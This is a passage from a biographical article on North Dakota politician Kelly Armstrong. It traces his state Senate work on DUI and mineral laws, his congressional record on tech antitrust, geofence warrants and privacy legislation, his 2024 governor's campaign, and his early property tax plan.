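# Kelly Armstrong: from North Dakota lawyer and congressman to governor

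## Lawyer, state senator and party chair, 2003–2018

Kelly Armstrong is an American lawyer and Republican politician who became the 34th governor of North Dakota on 15 December 2024. He comes from Dickinson, a city in the state's oil-producing southwest. He sat in the North Dakota Senate from December 2012 to November 2018 and chaired the state Republican Party from June 2015 to February 2018. He then represented North Dakota in the US House of Representatives from January 2019 to 14 December 2024.

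### How the state's politics work

North Dakota has about 800,000 people and has had a single seat in the US House since 1973. The seat is at-large, meaning its holder represents the whole state. Candidates for it face the same voters as candidates for governor, which makes the seat a natural route to the governorship.

The state legislature holds short regular sessions, only in odd-numbered years. The 2017 session ran from 3 January to 27 April, according to the North Dakota Legislative Council's *Final Bill Status Report* (2017). Between sessions, interim committees of legislators study particular subjects and prepare for the next round of bills. The legislature sometimes holds special sessions, including one in August 2016, but a senator who serves six years may see only three regular sessions, as Armstrong did.

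Parties choose their candidates in two steps. At a state convention in the spring, delegates can give a candidate the party's endorsement for an office. Other candidates may still run in the June primary, where voters choose the party's nominee for the November election.

Federal preemption, which matters later in Armstrong's career, is the overriding of state law by federal law on the same matter. Congress can state it expressly in a statute, or a court can find a state law invalid because it conflicts with a federal one. Congress can also press states to change their laws by attaching conditions to federal money, as it did with highway funds to bring the states to a common blood alcohol limit for drivers. A state can refuse the money and keep its law, which it cannot do under preemption.

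### Law practice and the family company

Armstrong earned a psychology degree from the University of North Dakota in 2001. He began his legal studies in Virginia, at the College of William & Mary, but returned after a year and took his law degree at North Dakota in 2003. He began his career in Grand Forks, working for a lifelong friend, Alex Reichert. He later moved home to Dickinson and opened the second office of their partnership, Reichert Armstrong. This account comes from *Meet Kelly*, the biography on his campaign website.

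The biography does not describe his cases. The best evidence on them comes from an article in the High Plains Reader, a Fargo newspaper. *GOP Congressional candidate instrumental in tougher DUI laws, convicted of DUI* (2018) called him a former DUI (driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs) defense attorney. He had defended people against the kind of charge whose penalties he would soon help to raise.

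In 2011 he joined Armstrong Corporation, an oil company from which his father's family business had grown since 1975, and he stayed as vice president until the end of 2018. Its work includes oil and gas exploration, farming and investment in local businesses. The Clerk of the House of Representatives' *Financial Disclosure Report* (2019), which Armstrong filed as a new member of Congress, shows that in 2018 the company paid him a salary of $77,019 and the state paid him $8,092. A family trust owned a third of the company, and he was the beneficiary of a third of the trust. He valued the trust's minerals and business assets at between $1 million and $5 million, since House members have to report only ranges.

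He also held a third of Armstrong Oil LLC, a separate firm with stakes in wells across western North Dakota. Some were working interests, whose owners pay a share of a well's costs, and others were royalties, whose owners receive a share of the revenue without paying those costs. While Armstrong sat on the state Senate's energy committee, he was therefore helping to write the rules for an industry that supplied most of his earnings. The disclosure does not link any of his bills to personal gain, and legislators are paid so little that they need other work, but his oil interests are still relevant to how one reads his record on minerals.

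### In the state Senate

Armstrong won his seat in District 36 in 2012 by beating Democrat Rich Brauhn, according to Ballotpedia's *Kelly Armstrong (North Dakota)*. By 2017 he chaired the Judiciary Committee, which handles criminal and civil law. He also sat on the Energy and Natural Resources Committee and chaired the Justice Reinvestment Committee. Justice reinvestment means holding down prison numbers and spending the savings on treatment and supervision. The North Dakota Legislative Branch's 2015 video index, *Biography for Senator Armstrong*, has 126 entries under his name, most of them on bills from the judiciary and energy committees.

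His first large piece of work was House Bill 1302, the drunk-driving law of 2013. The Insurance Journal's *Governor to Sign Tougher North Dakota DUI Laws* (2013) set out the main changes:

- First offenders with a blood alcohol content of 0.16 percent, twice the legal limit, would face jail or community service.
- A second arrest would bring at least ten days in jail.
- Repeat offenders would have to join the 24/7 sobriety program, under which they submit to frequent alcohol tests.

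Fines went up as well. Governor Jack Dalrymple signed the bill on 29 April 2013.

According to Armstrong's biography, he spearheaded this reform, and the High Plains Reader called him a "prime architect" of it. The drafting papers partly support this. The North Dakota Legislative Council's *Proposed Amendments to Reengrossed House Bill No. 1302* (2013), which its staff prepared for him on 28 March, would have replaced everything in the bill after its opening words. But on 23 April the Council drafted another full replacement, this time for Representative K. Koppelman, under which the Senate would give up its own version. Armstrong was plainly one of the main authors, but not the only one, and the bill had begun in the House.

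The same newspaper article, citing court records, reported that Armstrong had himself been convicted of DUI in Virginia in 2001. North Dakota suspended his license for 91 days because of the conviction. He challenged the suspension in court but dropped the case nine days later. The conviction came before he practiced law and twelve years before the bill.

He returned to DUI law in each of his later sessions. In 2015 he was the primary sponsor of Senate Bill 2154, on DUI sentencing, which became law. Two years later he was the only sponsor of Senate Bill 2176, which also revised the DUI statutes. The Senate passed it 43–0, according to Open States, a site that tracks state legislation. LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors* records that the governor signed it on 29 March 2017.

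Many of his other bills also concerned criminal law. In 2013 he was a primary sponsor of a successful bill on offenses whose penalty depends on a sum of money. The North Dakota Legislative Branch's *Bills Introduced by Senator Armstrong, Kelly M* lists his 2015 bills, including ones on mandatory sentences for armed offenders, sentencing for aggravated assault and the time limit for prosecuting human trafficking. All three became law. In 2017 he proposed changes to the grading of theft and marijuana offenses, including a more lenient rule under which misdemeanor marijuana convictions would no longer count as priors when a court calculated a mandatory prison term.

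Armstrong was the primary sponsor of thirteen measures in 2015, and twelve passed. The Senate voted 26 to 21 against the other, Senate Bill 2350, which would have changed the list of jobs that people may do without an electrician's license. His high success rate is not surprising, since his party held a supermajority in both chambers.

Two of his other bills dealt with the effects and the proceeds of the oil economy. Senate Bill 2103 of 2015, which he calls the "surge bill", gave state money to counties, cities and townships and paid for county and state highway projects. An emergency clause allowed it to take effect without the usual wait, and it reached the secretary of state on 24 February, well before most of that session's laws. Armstrong's biography and the North Dakota Governor's Office's *Gov Kelly Armstrong* both put the money at $2 billion. Both accounts come from his own side,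 and the bill's official title gives no total.

The other was Senate Bill 2134, which became law in 2017 and addressed a harder legal question. A state generally owns the beds of its navigable rivers, including the minerals beneath them. But when a federal dam turned a stretch of the Missouri River into Lake Sakakawea, the water covered private land, raising the question of whether the oil and gas underneath belonged to the state or to the families who had held the land before the flood. The North Dakota Legislative Branch's *Bills Introduced by Senator Armstrong* describes a bill on mineral ownership under land flooded by such dams, with retroactive effect, an appropriation and a line of credit in reserve. Armstrong presents it as a defense of private property against the state, and says that it kept the minerals with "the ranchers, farmers, and families".

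Technology barely features in Armstrong's record from these years. None of the bills he led in 2015 or 2017 dealt with digital privacy, data or computing. The closest he came was in a debate on House Bill 1328, which restricted police surveillance by drone. Representative Rick Becker introduced that bill in 2015 with eleven cosponsors, and Armstrong was not among them.

The bill applied the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, to unmanned aircraft. Under the North Dakota Legislative Branch's *Engrossed House Bill No. 1328*, police could not use what a drone had picked up to obtain a search warrant unless they had a warrant for the flight or one of several exceptions applied. A drone warrant also had to include a statement about the data police would collect. Becker's original text banned non-lethal weapons on police drones, but a committee removed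 the ban after law enforcement objected. The High Plains Reader's *North Dakota’s groundbreaking drones law may be changed* (2015) reported that many residents were surprised to learn that their new privacy law let police arm drones.

Armstrong spoke in the Senate debate on 2 April 2015, directly after Senator Mac Schneider, the Democrat who would run against him for Congress three years later. The Senate passed the bill 29–17. The North Dakota Legislative Branch's *Bill Videos for HB 1328* (2015) gives the order of speakers and the vote totals but not the individual votes, so it doesn't show which side Armstrong took. In 2017 he put his name to House Bill 1345, which revised the state's laws on open records and open meetings. That bill, which also passed, concerned public access to government rather than privacy or technology.

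### Party chair and candidate for Congress

On 6 June 2015 the state Republican committee met in Bismarck and unanimously chose Armstrong as chairman. His predecessor, Robert Harms, had told party officials the day before that he would not seek a second term. The chair leads the party's messaging and candidate recruitment. *Sen. Kelly Armstrong of Dickinson elected chair of ND Republican Party* (2015), a news report in the University of North Dakota's archive, reports that he planned to rebuild the party's volunteer base and fundraising, and to learn "how to run campaigns in the new digital world". He kept his state Senate seat, his law partnership and his post at the family company.

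When Armstrong became party chairman, Republicans already held every statewide executive office and supermajorities in the legislature. They did even better in 2016. Donald Trump carried the state by 36 points, compared with Mitt Romney's 19 in 2012, and Doug Burgum easily won the governorship. By Armstrong's count, the party also gained 17 legislative seats. His biography lists these results under his leadership, and they did come while he was chairman. But it is unclear how much a state chairman can contribute to a swing that size, and Trump also outperformed Romney in many other rural states.

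Armstrong gave up the chair in February 2018 to run for the US House. The seat was open because its Republican incumbent, Kevin Cramer, was running for the US Senate. In April the state convention endorsed Armstrong, and his main rival, Tom Campbell, withdrew, but Campbell's name stayed on the June primary ballot. Armstrong won with 37,054 votes, or 56.2 percent. Campbell received 17,692, more than a quarter of the total, and Tiffany Abentroth and Paul Schaffner shared most of the remainder.

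Armstrong won the general election with 60.2 percent of the vote to Schneider's 35.6 percent, while Charles Tuttle, an independent, took 4.1 percent. Republicans lost the House that November, so Armstrong, who had spent his whole political career in a supermajority, was about to join the minority. He told E&E News, which covers energy and environmental policy, that he would look for coalitions but not treat bipartisanship as a good in itself. "I'll fight with them at 1, and work with them at 1:30," he said of the Democrats.

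## Technology, privacy and party votes in Congress, 2019–2024

Armstrong won re-election to the House with 69 percent of the vote in 2020 and 62 percent in 2022. His party was in the minority for his first four years there. He did most of his work on technology through two committees. The Judiciary Committee handles antitrust law, copyright, the courts and the limits on government surveillance. The Energy and Commerce Committee covers telecommunications, consumer protection and how companies use personal data.

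### Committee seats

Armstrong served on the House Judiciary Committee from 2019 to 2021, according to Lakes Area Radio's *ND Rep. Kelly Armstrong Elevated to House Judiciary Committee* (2023). In late 2019 the committee took up the first impeachment of Donald Trump. Ben Cline, a Virginia Republican who sat next to Armstrong, later recalled looking to him for leadership in opposing it. Cline was speaking during farewell tributes in the Congressional Record (2024), so his account is probably somewhat generous. By July 2020 Armstrong was also one of five Republicans on the committee's antitrust subcommittee.

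He moved to the Energy and Commerce Committee at the start of the next Congress. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the committee's new Republican leader, named him as one of eight new Republican members on 14 January 2021, according to the broadcasting trade publication RBR. When Republicans took control of the House two years later, she became chair and Armstrong became vice chair. Committee Republicans announced their new rosters on 25 January 2023 (Dillon, 2023, *E&C Republicans elevate climate in subcommittee shakeup*). His press release, in The Minot Voice's *Armstrong to Serve as Vice Chair*, lists seats on the energy and oversight subcommittees and on Innovation, Data, and Commerce, which deals with consumer privacy.

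Also in January 2023, Armstrong joined the Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government, a Judiciary panel that Republicans had set up to investigate alleged abuses of power by federal agencies. In November the Republican Steering Committee recommended that he return to the full committee, in the seat Mike Johnson of Louisiana had vacated on becoming Speaker. The House elected him on 5 December, according to the Congressional Record's *Electing a Member to a Certain Standing Committee of the House* (2023). He resigned from the Oversight and Accountability Committee the next day. In a statement in KVRR's *Rep. Kelly Armstrong Recommended To Take Speaker Johnson’s Judiciary Seat*, he listed "defending civil liberties" among the work he wanted to continue.

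### The hearing of July 2020

On 29 July 2020 the antitrust subcommittee questioned Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Tim Cook of Apple, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Sundar Pichai of Google's parent company, Alphabet. All four appeared by video. The subcommittee had been investigating their companies for more than a year and had gathered millions of pages of evidence. The official transcript, the House Judiciary Committee's *Online Platforms and Market Power, Part 6* (2020), records three turns for Armstrong, who spent most of his time questioning Pichai.

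Armstrong opened with *The Federalist*, a conservative online magazine that Google had threatened to cut off from advertising money. According to The Federalist, the threat concerned comments that readers had left on its site. Armstrong used the case to make a point about market power rather than ask Pichai to defend the decision. He said that a company that loses the public's trust usually loses revenue too, but Google had not. He thought it fair to ask whether Google's dominance protected it from losing revenue when it offended half its users. This antitrust argument would need evidence that people wanted to leave Google and had nowhere to go, which he did not offer. He dropped the subject of political bias after a few sentences, while two other Republicans, Jim Jordan and Matt Gaetz, pressed Pichai about it at length.

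Armstrong's main topic was whether privacy rules help the largest firms. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, limits how companies collect and share personal data. Armstrong said that Google, citing the law, had stopped advertisers that year from exporting an identifier that links a person's online activity. Without it, advertisers could no longer combine Google's data with data from other platforms, so they had trouble comparing a campaign on Google with one elsewhere. Because Google still had the data, he thought a law meant to restrain companies like Google had strengthened its hold on the market.

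Pichai replied that he did not know about the identifier. *The Federalist* reported this answer as a response about cookies, which Armstrong raised only later. When Armstrong said that Google's share of digital advertising had grown since the GDPR took effect, Pichai pointed out that ad prices had fallen by 40 percent in ten years. That is some evidence of competition, but it doesn't address Google's share. Armstrong's figure has a weakness too, because Google's share could have grown for reasons unrelated to the law. Armstrong called himself "a strong privacy advocate" and did not argue against privacy law as such, but he warned that when Congress sets out to regulate big companies, it usually hurts small ones more.

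Armstrong later applied the same reasoning to Google's own policies. Google planned to retire third-party cookies, small files that let advertising firms follow a person from one website to another. Armstrong asked whether the change would hurt Google as it would its rivals, or whether Google had other ways of collecting the information. Pichai said Google did not use Gmail data for ads but conceded that it had data from services whose users had agreed to personalized advertising.

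Armstrong then turned to YouTube, which Google owns. In 2015 Google had announced that advertisers could buy YouTube ads only through its own tools, citing privacy as one reason. He objected that the data had not gone away and that Google now had more control over it. He said Google was using privacy "as a cudgel to beat down the competition". Pichai answered that Facebook, Snapchat and Pinterest also made advertisers use their tools. Armstrong accepted that some companies' policies protected users, and gave Apple's encryption as an example.

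Armstrong asked Bezos narrower questions and got clearer answers. Amazon sells its own brands alongside independent sellers' products, and its policy barred it from using an individual seller's data to develop those brands. The policy allowed aggregate data, which combines figures from multiple sellers. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, had already called this a loophole, and Armstrong asked how small a group could be. Bezos confirmed that Amazon used aggregate data even when a product had only two or three sellers. With two sellers, a combined figure may reveal a great deal about each, especially if one sells very little. Bezos maintained that Amazon staff who read an aggregate report could not tell how many sellers it covered. He also promised to give the subcommittee the results of an internal investigation into the use of sellers' data.

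James Sensenbrenner, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, concluded that the antitrust laws were sound and the problem was enforcement. Armstrong called the concentration of market power significant but did not say which laws he would change. In September 2022 he was one of 39 Republicans who voted for the Merger Filing Fee Modernization Act, which raised the fees companies pay to notify the government of their largest mergers. It also gave state attorneys general more say over which courts hear their antitrust cases. Because the law did not change the basic rules on monopoly, his vote is consistent with either Sensenbrenner's position or a tougher one.

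### Geofence warrants

At the end of his first turn, Armstrong raised the privacy problem of geofence warrants, which had little to do with competition. These court orders make a company hand over data on every device that was in a given area at a given time. Police usually identify a suspect before asking a judge for permission to search that person's property or records. A geofence warrant lets them start with a place and time, such as the block around a robbery, and look for a suspect among the people who were there.

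Google received many of these orders because its large Location History database recorded the movements of users who had turned the feature on. Police first obtained records for the devices inside the boundary. They could then ask for more location data and subscriber details on particular accounts, as Fox News (2020) explained in its report on the hearing.

The Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to be based on probable cause, meaning good reason to expect that a search will turn up evidence of a crime, and to specify what officers will search. Armstrong argued that geofence warrants meet neither condition because they cover anyone who happened to be nearby. He called them "essentially general warrants", referring to the open-ended search orders that British officials used in the American colonies and that the amendment was meant to outlaw.

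The argument for geofence warrants is that a judge has to approve each one, and that police may have good reason to think the culprit's phone is in the database even if nearly everyone else in it is innocent. The disagreement is therefore about what police must have probable cause to believe. If they need grounds to suspect each person whose records they see, almost no geofence warrant could be valid, but many could be if police need only grounds to believe that the records contain evidence.

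Citing court filings, Armstrong said that geofence requests to Google rose by about 1,500 percent from 2017 to 2018 and by another 500 percent from 2018 to 2019. Taken literally, that is a sixteenfold increase followed by a sixfold one, or about 96 times as many requests in 2019 as in 2017. He gave no totals, and percentages this large are easier to reach from a low starting point.

Albert Fox Cahn, who directed the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a New York privacy group, welcomed Armstrong's questions the same day. In a statement from S.T.O.P. (2020), he said that one order could allow a search of hundreds or even thousands of people, and that the judges approving it could not know how much data they were handing over. His group wanted New York to ban the practice.

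Armstrong proposed treating location data as the content of a communication under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. Federal law protects content, such as the text of an email, more strongly than records about an account. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the change would have stopped police from making broad demands based on device location. That may be too optimistic, because police were already getting warrants for this data, and Armstrong's complaint was about how many people a single warrant covered. Congress would probably have had to limit how broad the warrants could be as well.

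Pichai did not say yes or no when asked whether he agreed, but he said the subject was important enough for Congress to oversee and that Google had begun to delete location records automatically after a set period. Fox News reported that the default period was 18 months and that the change did not affect the settings of people who already had Location History switched on. Police could therefore still obtain 18 months of a new user's movements, and possibly more of an existing user's.

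Armstrong replied that people would be "terrified" to learn what the police could obtain, and that Congress had to act. This is a natural concern for a former defense lawyer, and his reply made his position much clearer than it had been in the state Senate's debate on police drones.

### A national privacy law

In 2021, his first year on the Energy and Commerce Committee, Armstrong was among the Republicans who called for major changes to Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Broadband Breakfast's *New Leadership and Priorities for Republican-Led Energy and Commerce Committee* described him as "a vocal critic of Big Tech".

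The committee's most ambitious technology bill of those years was the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022. The United States had no general privacy law, only federal rules for particular kinds of data and a growing number of state laws. The bill would have let companies collect only the data they needed to provide a product or service, and let consumers correct or delete the data companies held on them. It would also have banned discriminatory uses of data and algorithms, according to Eggerton's *California Democrats Differ Over Comprehensive Federal Privacy Legislation*. McMorris Rodgers, one of its sponsors, told the committee that Congress had never come so close to a national standard. In her *Opening Statement of Republican Leader Cathy McMorris Rodgers* (2022), she said the bill would stop large technology companies from tracking people for profit without their consent.

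The bill would have set a national standard by preempting many state privacy laws, and California's strong law was among those at risk. SiliconANGLE's *House panel votes to pass landmark privacy bill* (2022) noted that some legislators feared it would weaken protections people already had. The committee approved the bill by 53 votes to 2 on 20 July 2022. Hendrix's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act Clears Committee* (2022) reported that both votes against came from California Democrats, Anna Eshoo and Nanette Díaz Barragán.

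Armstrong voted for the privacy bill, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Roll Call Vote #137* (2022). Every other Republican who took part also voted for it, so the vote is weak evidence of his personal views. It does show that he was willing to let Congress displace state law on a technology question. Three years later, as governor, he opposed a federal moratorium on state AI laws, but the privacy bill differed in an important way because it would have replaced state protections with federal ones.

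The vote is harder to reconcile with his warnings about the GDPR. A single national law would spare small companies the cost of following many state laws, which fits his concern for them. But the bill would also have restricted data sharing, and he had argued in 2020 that such restrictions favor companies that already hold a lot of data. The committee sent its report on the bill to the House on 30 December 2022, according to The Lobby's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act*, days before that Congress ended. The House never voted on the bill.

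At the same meeting, Armstrong had more direct influence on a smaller bill about notarizing documents online. The committee adopted his replacement text by voice vote and then approved the bill 56–0, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup Action Sheet* (2022). In February 2023 he introduced a new version, which set minimum standards for electronic and remote notarization and required federal and state courts to recognize these notarizations. Here too he was willing to have Congress set a rule for the states, though on a matter unlikely to cause much dispute.

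### Surveillance bills and artificial intelligence

Armstrong was also interested in surveillance by intelligence agencies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets them collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each target. The agencies also pick up messages from Americans in contact with those foreigners. Critics in both parties want officials to get a warrant before searching the collected material for an American's messages, but intelligence officials have argued that the requirement would slow urgent investigations.

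In November 2023 Armstrong cosponsored H.R. 6262, a bill to reform and limit these surveillance powers. The Congressional Record's *Armstrong, Kelly (a Representative from North Dakota)*, an index of his activity that year, also lists him as a cosponsor of a bill to limit when the federal government can force the disclosure of information that journalists have gathered. He introduced another bill to stop the Internal Revenue Service from collecting the names of donors to tax-exempt organizations.

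Armstrong also backed many criminal justice bills, continuing his work in the state Senate. In 2023 he proposed ending the difference in sentencing between crack and powder cocaine offenses, and stopping judges from considering at sentencing any conduct of which a jury had acquitted the defendant. He cosponsored bills on civil forfeiture, the seizure of property linked to crime, and on sealing minor criminal records. Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican who worked with him on the Judiciary Committee, said in her farewell tribute that his experience as a defense attorney gave him insight into these issues. His objection to geofence warrants fits this work at least as well as it fits his criticism of technology companies.

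His congressional record contains much less on artificial intelligence. The term does not appear in any of the entries for bills he introduced or cosponsored in 2023, although AI was a major topic in Washington by then. The closest is a bill he cosponsored to fund joint American and Israeli defense projects in emerging technologies. The 2022 privacy bill, which would have banned discriminatory algorithms, would have affected companies' use of AI more directly.

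### Votes against most of his party

Several prominent votes put Armstrong at odds with most House Republicans. In January 2021 he refused to support the challenge to Joe Biden's victory in the 2020 election. In a joint letter, he and six other Republicans gave some credence to claims of fraud but said Congress had no authority to influence the outcome. On 19 July 2022 he was one of 47 Republicans who voted for the Respect for Marriage Act, which protected same-sex marriage in federal law, and a motion to censure him at a state party meeting failed by 28 votes to 26. In June 2023 he helped to block a censure of Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, because he thought its $16 million fine excessive. Trump called for primary challenges to all 20 Republicans who had helped to block it. Armstrong voted for the censure a week later, after its sponsors removed the fine. That December he was one of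 105 Republicans who voted to expel George Santos of New York, after the House Ethics Committee concluded that Santos had broken federal law. But Armstrong did not generally oppose his party. In the same month he introduced the resolution that directed House committees to continue their impeachment inquiry into Biden, and when he left Congress a year later, the colleagues who praised him included Jim Jordan, the Judiciary chairman and a close Trump ally.

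## The 2024 election for governor and the first months in office

Doug Burgum, a Republican and former software executive, had been governor since December 2016 and could have run again in 2024. In November 2022, voters limited governors to two four-year terms, but the limit counts only elections from 2023 onward. Burgum ran for president instead, dropped out in December 2023, and announced on 22 January 2024 that he would not seek a third term.

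Armstrong entered the race the next day, giving up the chance of a fourth term in the House. In the first days of his campaign, he promised lower taxes, less regulation and a larger workforce. Tom Campbell, his main rival for the House nomination in 2018, had also started a campaign for governor. After Armstrong entered, Campbell withdrew and ran for the House seat instead. Lieutenant Governor Tammy Miller announced her candidacy on 15 February, which left Armstrong with one serious Republican opponent.

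### The primary against Tammy Miller

Miller, an accountant, had been chief executive of Border States Electric, an employee-owned supplier of electrical equipment. By her account, its sales grew from $485 million to more than $2.5 billion. She joined Burgum's office in 2020 and became lieutenant governor in early 2023, according to News Dakota. Burgum endorsed her and argued that North Dakota did not need a lawyer as governor. Miller said that the state had done well under governors from private industry and that running it was much like running her company.

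Armstrong took on that comparison in the first primary debate, on 23 April. A chief executive can give orders to employees, he pointed out, but legislators, county commissioners and city commissioners do not work for the governor. If the state paid to lower people's property tax bills, for example, local governments could then raise their own taxes, so he argued that a governor needed to involve legislators and local officials from the start. Miller called it "a little insulting" to suggest that a chief executive had no relationships, according to the transcript in Prairie Public's *Armstrong and Miller face off in North Dakota primary debate* (2024). Armstrong had identified a real difficulty, which his own tax plan would have to deal with, although Burgum's two terms show that a governor can come straight from business.

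Armstrong also objected to Miller calling him a career politician. He said he had been a part-time legislator while working as a lawyer and at his family's company, and that Miller had been in Bismarck as long as he had been in Washington. He said she arrived in June 2019, which is earlier than the date News Dakota gave.

The two candidates had similar platforms. Ballotpedia's *Two candidates are running in the Republican primary election for Governor* (2024) listed lower taxes, more energy production and more resources for the police as positions they shared. Both supported Donald Trump and competed over who had done so more faithfully. Miller said she had been the first candidate to endorse him, while Armstrong cited his defense of Trump during the House investigations.

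Blaze Media's *Rep. Kelly Armstrong wins North Dakota Republican gubernatorial primary* noted that Trump endorsed Armstrong less than a year after calling for someone to challenge him over his vote on Adam Schiff. The state's US senators, John Hoeven and Kevin Cramer, also backed him. Hoeven's endorsement on 2 April helped counter Burgum's because Hoeven had been governor for ten years. On 6 April Armstrong, by then the party's endorsed candidate, chose Michelle Strinden, a state representative from Fargo, as his running mate. Miller stayed in the race with Josh Teigen, the state's commerce commissioner.

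One of the clearer policy disagreements in the April debate was over the Legacy Fund, which saves part of the state's oil tax revenue. Armstrong complained that the public could not see where about $800 million in international investments had gone. He said Norway's national fund lets people look up every investment online. He also objected to putting money into banks that had pledged to reach net zero carbon emissions, which he saw as funding the decline of North Dakota's own industries. Miller replied that the fund already had an online tool and that its meetings were open to the public.

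Most of the bitterness was in the advertising. Miller had said on television that she once held off robbers at her parents' store with a shotgun until the sheriff arrived. Armstrong answered with an ad that called her "Tall Tale Tammy". She replied that he was a politician and a trial lawyer and that both struggle with the truth, according to *Shotguns, dead dogs, liars and courtrooms* (2024), a High Plains Reader column by a longtime observer of the state's politics. Her spokesman attacked him for the kind of people he had chosen to defend. When she accused him of insider trading in Congress, he ran an ad that said in large letters that she was lying. The columnist thought it was the meanest campaign he had ever seen.

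In the debate Miller called Armstrong's ads "fake news" but disputed only their claim that she had not supported Trump. She repeated the shotgun story, adding that the police had taken 30 minutes to come from Devils Lake. Armstrong insisted that his campaign was positive, which is hard to reconcile with his ads. At a later debate the moderators asked each of them to say something kind about the other. Miller said he seemed to be a good father, and Armstrong called her "an incredibly successful business person".

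Armstrong won the primary easily despite the attacks. Three polls in May put him between 38 and 41 points ahead, and on 11 June he received 67,704 votes to 24,784, or 73.2 percent to 26.8 percent. In the Associated Press report *US Rep. Kelly Armstrong wins North Dakota’s GOP primary for governor*, Dura (2024) described him as being in "a commanding position" for November.

### The general election

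North Dakota last elected a Democratic governor in 1988. In 2024, the state party, called the Democratic-Nonpartisan League, nominated state senator Merrill Piepkorn. Michael Coachman, who had sought statewide office several times, ran as an independent.

Voters also had to decide on Measure 4, a proposal to end property taxes based on a property's assessed value. Armstrong and Piepkorn both opposed it. In the 10 October debate, Armstrong warned that small communities would lose local control and that the state would have to cut programs to fill the gap. Coachman argued that people who can lose a home over unpaid tax do not really own it (Achterling, 2024, *4 major takeaways from North Dakota governor debate*). Voters rejected the measure in November.

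Four days later Coachman claimed that Armstrong, who had oil interests, had stood to gain from his own 2017 bill on minerals under Lake Sakakawea and had failed to disclose it. Armstrong denied this, saying the state had not withheld payments on any of his mineral acres during the ownership disputes. That answers the most direct version of the charge, but a person with oil holdings might still benefit from clearer ownership rules in other ways.

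The governor sits on the three-member Industrial Commission, which regulates oil and gas. Armstrong promised to stay out of its votes on his father's operating company and on anything else in which he had a unique interest (Achterling, 2024, *North Dakota Governor candidates debate Measure 2, ethics in Bismarck*). Because the promise covered only unique interests, it would not apply to decisions that affected the whole industry, even if they also affected his income.

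Armstrong won on 5 November with 68.3 percent of the vote. Piepkorn received 26.0 percent and Coachman 5.6 percent. Armstrong carried 51 of the 53 counties, losing only Rolette and Sioux. He took 56 percent in Cass County, which includes Fargo and was his narrowest win, and 81 percent in his home county, Stark.

### Technology in the campaign

Technology was a minor subject. In the April debate, Miller brought up data centers and AI. She praised Applied Digital's computing site in Ellendale, a small town in the southeast, as the kind of business that could keep young people in the state, and she wanted universities to lead in the use of AI. Armstrong's main interest in technology was telehealth, which he thought could get mental health care to rural patients quickly.

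In August, Teigen, still commerce commissioner after losing the primary as Miller's running mate, disclosed that two companies had approached him and Burgum about building AI data centers in North Dakota. According to Data Center Dynamics, each project would start at 500 megawatts to 1 gigawatt and could grow to 10 gigawatts, at a cost of up to $125 billion.

Armstrong sounded wary of very large projects that autumn. On 6 September he doubted that the state could handle "$2 billion economic development with no plan to build housing" or recruit workers. He said that with 15,000 to 30,000 jobs already open, a new business would take employees from existing ones. In October he said the state did not need "a bunch of trillion dollar infrastructure projects" at that point.

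Armstrong did not mention data centers in either remark, as Achterling reported them, and his reasoning only partly applies to them. Data centers take many workers to build but few to run. Electricity is the harder constraint, and in April Armstrong had noted forecasts that the Bakken, the state's western oil region, would run out of power.

Armstrong's most specific technology proposal was about pornography. In September he said that people should have to prove their age to enter a pornographic website (Achterling, 2024, *Armstrong, Piepkorn talk workforce, culture war issues during first debate*). He was less worried about the books his children might find in a library than about what they could get on their phones. Age checks can also require adults to identify themselves, which one might expect to trouble someone who had worked so much on privacy in Congress.

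On the day of the 2024 primary, anonymous text messages falsely told voters that Julie Fedorchak, a Republican running for the House seat Armstrong was leaving, had dropped out. As governor, Armstrong signed a bill that extended the state's law on false political advertising to text messages, phone calls and social media posts, according to KVRR's *Gov. Armstrong signs 2 bills affecting North Dakota political communications, advertising*. The North Dakota Monitor (2025) reported that the same legislature considered disclaimers for AI-generated political content.

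### From Congress to the governor's office

Armstrong had to leave the House early because North Dakota's governors take office in mid-December, before Congress finishes its term. He submitted his resignation on 14 December 2024, effective at midnight, with the words "It's been an honor. Time to go home." He and Strinden took office the next day. Fedorchak, who had won his seat, could not start until the new Congress met on 3 January, so the state had no House member for almost three weeks. The theme of the inaugural gala was baseball, which Armstrong had played and coached.

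Fedorchak's move to Washington also left her seat open on the Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities. On 6 January, in one of his first appointments, Armstrong gave the seat to Jill Kringstad, a member of the commission's staff.

Armstrong's first public row was over flags. President Joe Biden had ordered them to half-staff after Jimmy Carter's death, and the mourning period overlapped with Trump's inauguration on 20 January. Armstrong ordered flags in North Dakota raised to full staff for the day and lowered again afterwards, which drew criticism.

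### Property tax

Armstrong set out his property tax plan in his first State of the State address, on 7 January 2025. Unlike Measure 4, which would have taken away the power to levy the tax, his plan used money from the Legacy Fund to pay homeowners' bills, with the aim of eventually bringing the tax on primary residences to zero. It also offered larger credits to older people and people with disabilities, and limited increases in any property tax to 3 percent.

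The limit addressed the problem he had described in the debate with Miller. If the state pays part of a homeowner's bill, a city or county can raise its taxes without the homeowner noticing much, and the state's money then pays for local spending rather than relief. The limit makes that harder, though a tax that rose the full 3 percent every year would still be about a third higher after ten years.

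The 3 percent limit also restricts elected local governments, whose independence Armstrong had defended against Measure 4. He could fairly say that the limit does much less to local control than abolishing property tax would. But a town whose costs rise faster than 3 percent has to find other revenue or cut services because of a limit it did not choose. The plan's other weakness is that homeowners' relief now depends partly on the Legacy Fund's ability to keep paying for it.

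Armstrong testified for the plan before the House Finance and Taxation Committee, where Representative Mike Nathe was carrying the legislation. On 18 February he signed his first bill of the session, introduced by Senator Mark Weber, which widened eligibility for the primary residence tax credit. He signed the rest of the package on 3 May, less than four months after the address. Armstrong had campaigned on his ability to work with legislators, and the plan's quick passage was strong evidence of that ability, though his party's supermajorities in both chambers certainly helped.

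### The library veto and the censure

Armstrong's worst conflict with his own party came in April 2025, when he vetoed a bill to restrict explicit content in public libraries. He said he could not predict the next literary masterpiece but wanted it "available in a library."

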